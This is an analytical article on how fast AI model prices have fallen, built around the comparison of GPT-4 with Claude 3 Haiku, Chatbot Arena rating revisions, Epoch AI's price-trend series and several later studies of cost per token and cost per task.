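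A change in the calculation is a more likely cause than a change in public taste. In Epoch AI's price dataset, which runs to February 2025, Haiku still had 1179 points and GPT-4-0314 had 1186, almost the same as in March 2024. Since then, Arena has revised its methods several times. In July 2025 it tightened its filter for repeated prompts, which now removes about 10% of votes, and its filter for conversations in which users try to get a model to reveal its identity. The same month, it changed how it weights battles, to correct for some models appearing more often than others. In January 2026 it rebuilt its data pipeline, though it said this hardly affected the ranks.

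Style control is the most obvious possible cause. It seems to have been the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, because Arena's changelog that month announced an exception for the search leaderboard. If the GPT-4s of 2023 wrote shorter and plainer answers than their rivals, style control would have lifted them in this way. But other changes could have had the same effect, and Arena has not published a breakdown of the causes.

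Another oddity in the November list is that Granite 4.2 3B, an IBM model with only 3 billion parameters, ranked 305th, two places above the original GPT-4. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with 3 billion of them can run on a laptop. Granite 4.2 3B ranked only one place behind Granite 4.2 8B, which is more than twice its size.

Granite 4.2 3B and GPT-4-0314 were never compared directly in the Arena, because Granite joined the leaderboard on 1 September 2026, more than five months after OpenAI shut GPT-4-0314 down. Their comparison relies entirely on votes between each of them and other models, cast at different times and on different prompts. Singh and colleagues warn about this kind of indirect comparison. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed, produced a different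 final ranking than keeping all four. A two-place difference also probably means a score gap of only a point or two.

So the list is decent evidence that Granite and GPT-4-0314 are close, though it does not establish that Granite is better, even at chat. It is also decent evidence that a model small enough for a laptop can now give everyday answers that people like about as much as those of the best model of 2023. Granite's Arena rank does not show how much it knows. Llama 3.2 3B, a model of the same size from September 2024, scored 64 on MMLU, 22 points below GPT-4-0314. Granite 4.2 3B is two years newer and may have closed part of that gap.

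## What does the episode say about how fast AI prices fall?

The price drop from GPT-4 to Haiku is weak evidence about how fast AI prices fall in general. The price fell by a factor of 75 per year, or more than 300 with a later starting date. Most researchers who track the lowest price for reaching a fixed score find that it falls by a factor of 5 to 50 per year, and the price of AI across the whole market has fallen far more slowly.

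### The rate from two prices

A price drop between two dates converts to a yearly rate like this:

yearly rate = (old price / new price)^(365 / days between them)

On the input-heavy blend, GPT-4 cost $37.50 and Haiku cost $0.50, a ratio of 75. GPT-4-0314 came out on 14 March 2023 and Haiku exactly 365 days later, so the yearly rate is also 75. GPT-4-0613 came out on 13 June 2023, only 274 days before Haiku, and the same ratio then gives a much higher rate:

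75^(365/274) ≈ 315

The earlier date, March 2023, is right for either version of GPT-4, even though Haiku clearly beat only GPT-4-0613 in the votes. GPT-4-0314 cost the same as GPT-4-0613 and had a higher rating, so customers could already buy GPT-4-0613's level of Arena performance for $37.50 in March 2023.

The figure of 75 also depends on the end date. According to Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on the science test GPQA just before Haiku was Mistral Large, at $6. Prices fell by a factor of about 6 a year if the calculation ends on 12 March 2024, 75 if it ends a day later, and 26 if it ends in December 2024, when the lowest price was $0.12. The price of a fixed score falls in steps, whenever a cheaper model arrives, and people noticed Haiku because its step was so large.

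### Epoch AI's price series

In its 2025 study, Epoch AI used all of the steps. The researchers fixed a score on a test, such as GPT-4-0314's 33% on GPQA. They went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any model before it. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

log₁₀(price) = a − b × years

The price on this line falls by a factor of 10^b every year. Here is the series for GPT-4-0314's GPQA score, in dollars per million tokens on the input-heavy blend.

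| Date in the data | New cheapest model | Price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4-0314 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | **Claude 3 Haiku** | **$0.50** | **$1.38** |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Epoch AI rounds the slope of this line to a 40-fold price drop per year. Haiku cost about a third of what the line predicts for its date, but it hardly affects the slope. Refitting the line to the prices in the table gives a 42-fold drop per year with Haiku and a 41-fold drop without it. Leaving out Phi-4 instead raises the rate to 75-fold, because the price barely moved between May and December 2024.

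Epoch AI fitted 21 such lines, each for a score that was a record when a model first reached it. The fitted price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA and is based on four models released within seven months. The 21 lines draw on only 36 distinct prices, so they are far from independent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a more modest figure, a drop of more than 10-fold between April 2023 and March 2025.

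Haiku appears in six of the 21 series. In five of them, it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the cheapest model, and the lowest price fell only from $0.75 to $0.50. On the coding test HumanEval, for instance, customers could already match GPT-4-0314's score with GPT-3.5 Turbo at a fiftieth of GPT-4's price. Haiku lowered the price sharply only on GPQA, from $6 to $0.50. It qualified there through an exact tie, and neither model did much better than guessing.

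Haiku's Arena rating of 1179 was seven points too low for inclusion in Epoch AI's series for GPT-4-0314's rating of 1186. That gap is little more than the margin of error on Haiku's rating, but Epoch AI's rule doesn't account for error. GPT-4-0613, which Haiku did beat, has no Arena series because its rating was never a record.

The date when GPT-4's performance became available at Haiku's price therefore depends on the test. The last column gives the yearly fall in price implied by Epoch AI's fitted prices.

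| Test | GPT-4-0314's score | First available at $0.50 or less | Model | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33% | March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 40× |
| HumanEval | 67% | March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 37× |
| Chatbot Arena | 1186 | May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75× |
| MMLU | 86% | February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16× |

Two of these dates are uncertain. Epoch AI lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13, but Google may have set that price after the launch. If so, the Arena date could move to June 2024, when Google's Gemma 2 models also passed 1186 at well under $0.50. The MMLU date may be slightly late, because Epoch AI's data include no MMLU score for DeepSeek-V3, a strong model that cost $0.48 in December 2024.

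On Arena, the fitted rate happens to equal the 75-fold annual price drop found by comparing GPT-4 with Haiku directly. That simple comparison therefore gave a reasonable estimate of how fast the price of GPT-4-level Arena performance fell, even though Haiku was just below that level. For general knowledge, it greatly overstated how fast prices fell. Customers who needed GPT-4's MMLU score could not get it at Haiku's price until almost two years after GPT-4's release.

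A chart made in April 2024 by Karina Nguyen, who worked at Anthropic, made Haiku look like more of a breakthrough on MMLU. It plotted models' prices per token against their MMLU scores. Willison (2024) noted in *The cost of AI reasoning over time* that Haiku had the lowest ratio of cost to score. By Epoch AI's figures, Haiku cost 0.7 cents per MMLU point, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.1 cents and GPT-4 Turbo 17 cents. But a low ratio doesn't help a customer who needs a score of 86%, because buying more tokens from a model that scores 71% doesn't turn it into one that scores 86%.

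### Later estimates

Researchers have since measured the fall in several other ways. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first posted in November 2025, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked the lowest prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Roodman and Emberson (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for the whole market.

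| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a fixed score | Up to February 2025 | 9–900×, median 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, adjusted for score | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5–10× |
| Demirer and colleagues | Lowest input price at GPT-4's level on an index of eight benchmarks | Two years | About 32× |
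| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7× |

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA and 11.7 a year on a set of competition maths problems. The estimate for a software engineering test was a factor of 4.7 a year, but it used so few models that the data are compatible with no fall at all.

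They give three reasons for finding a slower fall than Epoch AI did. They account for the number of tokens used, and newer models use more. Their price data start in April 2024, so they would miss any unusually fast fall in the technology's first years. They also have almost ten times as many models per test as Epoch AI.

The second reason is doubtful, because prices do not seem to have fallen faster in the early period. When Epoch AI dropped its data from before January 2024, its median rate of price decline rose from 50 to 200 times a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also dates the start of faster price falls to May 2024, although its trend lines fit the prices poorly.

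Another difference, which probably matters more, is that Epoch AI starts each series with the model that set the record, when that score costs the most to achieve and its price has the furthest to fall. Gundlach and colleagues pool scores of all levels. When they split up their GPQA results, costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. GPT-4 was a record-setting model in March 2023, the kind whose performance gets cheaper fastest.

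To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and sell these models, so competition should keep their prices close to their running costs. The models' benchmark costs fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year, or about 3 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for Haiku because Anthropic has not published the model's size or running costs.

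While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. If computing a given amount of text becomes 10 times cheaper but setting a new record takes 100 times as much text, the new record costs 10 times as much as the last one. The rise had not yet begun when Haiku came out. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which shared first place on the Arena, cost $30 and $15 on the input-heavy blend, both less than GPT-4 had cost a year earlier.

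Demirer and colleagues found the largest total fall in price, roughly 1,000-fold in two years for models in GPT-4's class. Yet the average price developers paid stayed roughly flat in 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they spent the savings on better models. On the index Demirer and colleagues use, where GPT-4 scores 0.24, the typical token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year.

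Their data also suggest that the lowest price may be a poor measure of what customers save. Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same index score, but most traffic still went to closed models. Either the index doesn't measure something that customers value, or customers have other reasons to avoid the cheapest models, such as privacy concerns or a lack of support.

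Zhu's much lower rate measures something different, the change in the price of a given capability across all models, expensive as well as cheap. Zhu's index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's own price would have fallen by only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. GPT-4's price never changed, so such an index would not have included any of the drop from GPT-4 to Haiku.

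Zhu also cites an OECD index of AI prices that covers the period when Haiku came out. The index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of 2.4 a year. It includes other kinds of AI besides text models, but it suggests that prices across the whole market were not falling 75-fold a year even then.

### Cost per task

Price per token was a fair basis for comparing Haiku with GPT-4 because both models answered directly. It works badly for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI left them out of its 2025 price series for this reason.

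Price per token and cost per task can even move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that reaching the same score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million in December. The cost fell to about a third. Since the number of tokens fell to less than an eighth, the price per token must have nearly tripled, and a customer looking only at list prices would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive.

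A model's cost per task also varies with how long it works, and customers can often get a better score by letting it work longer. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from the AI evaluator METR, therefore defines cost as the least spending needed for a model to reach a chosen score. A model that can't reach the score at any budget has no finite cost. Haiku probably had no finite cost for matching GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, since writing longer answers can't make up for much missing knowledge.

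Roodman's report applies this approach to five benchmarks in maths, science and games such as chess. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. That leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year (0.53⁴), which is the 13-fold yearly fall in the table. At that rate, GPT-4's $37.50 would have dropped to about $2.90 in a year. Haiku cost a sixth of that. It may have been an unusually good deal, but more likely part of its low price reflected its lower capability.

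The example that accompanies the report has the same weakness as the comparison between GPT-4 and Haiku. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) starts with a model from OpenAI's o3 series that could score 75% on GPQA in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the drop as roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, which is more than 80-fold a year and six times faster than the report's average.

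After adjusting for capability, Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen at all. But that result relies on token counts that were measured only once, in mid-2026, and that Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of the cheapest. They are too limited to contradict the 13-fold figure, which remains the best available estimate for a customer who wants a fixed score at the lowest cost.
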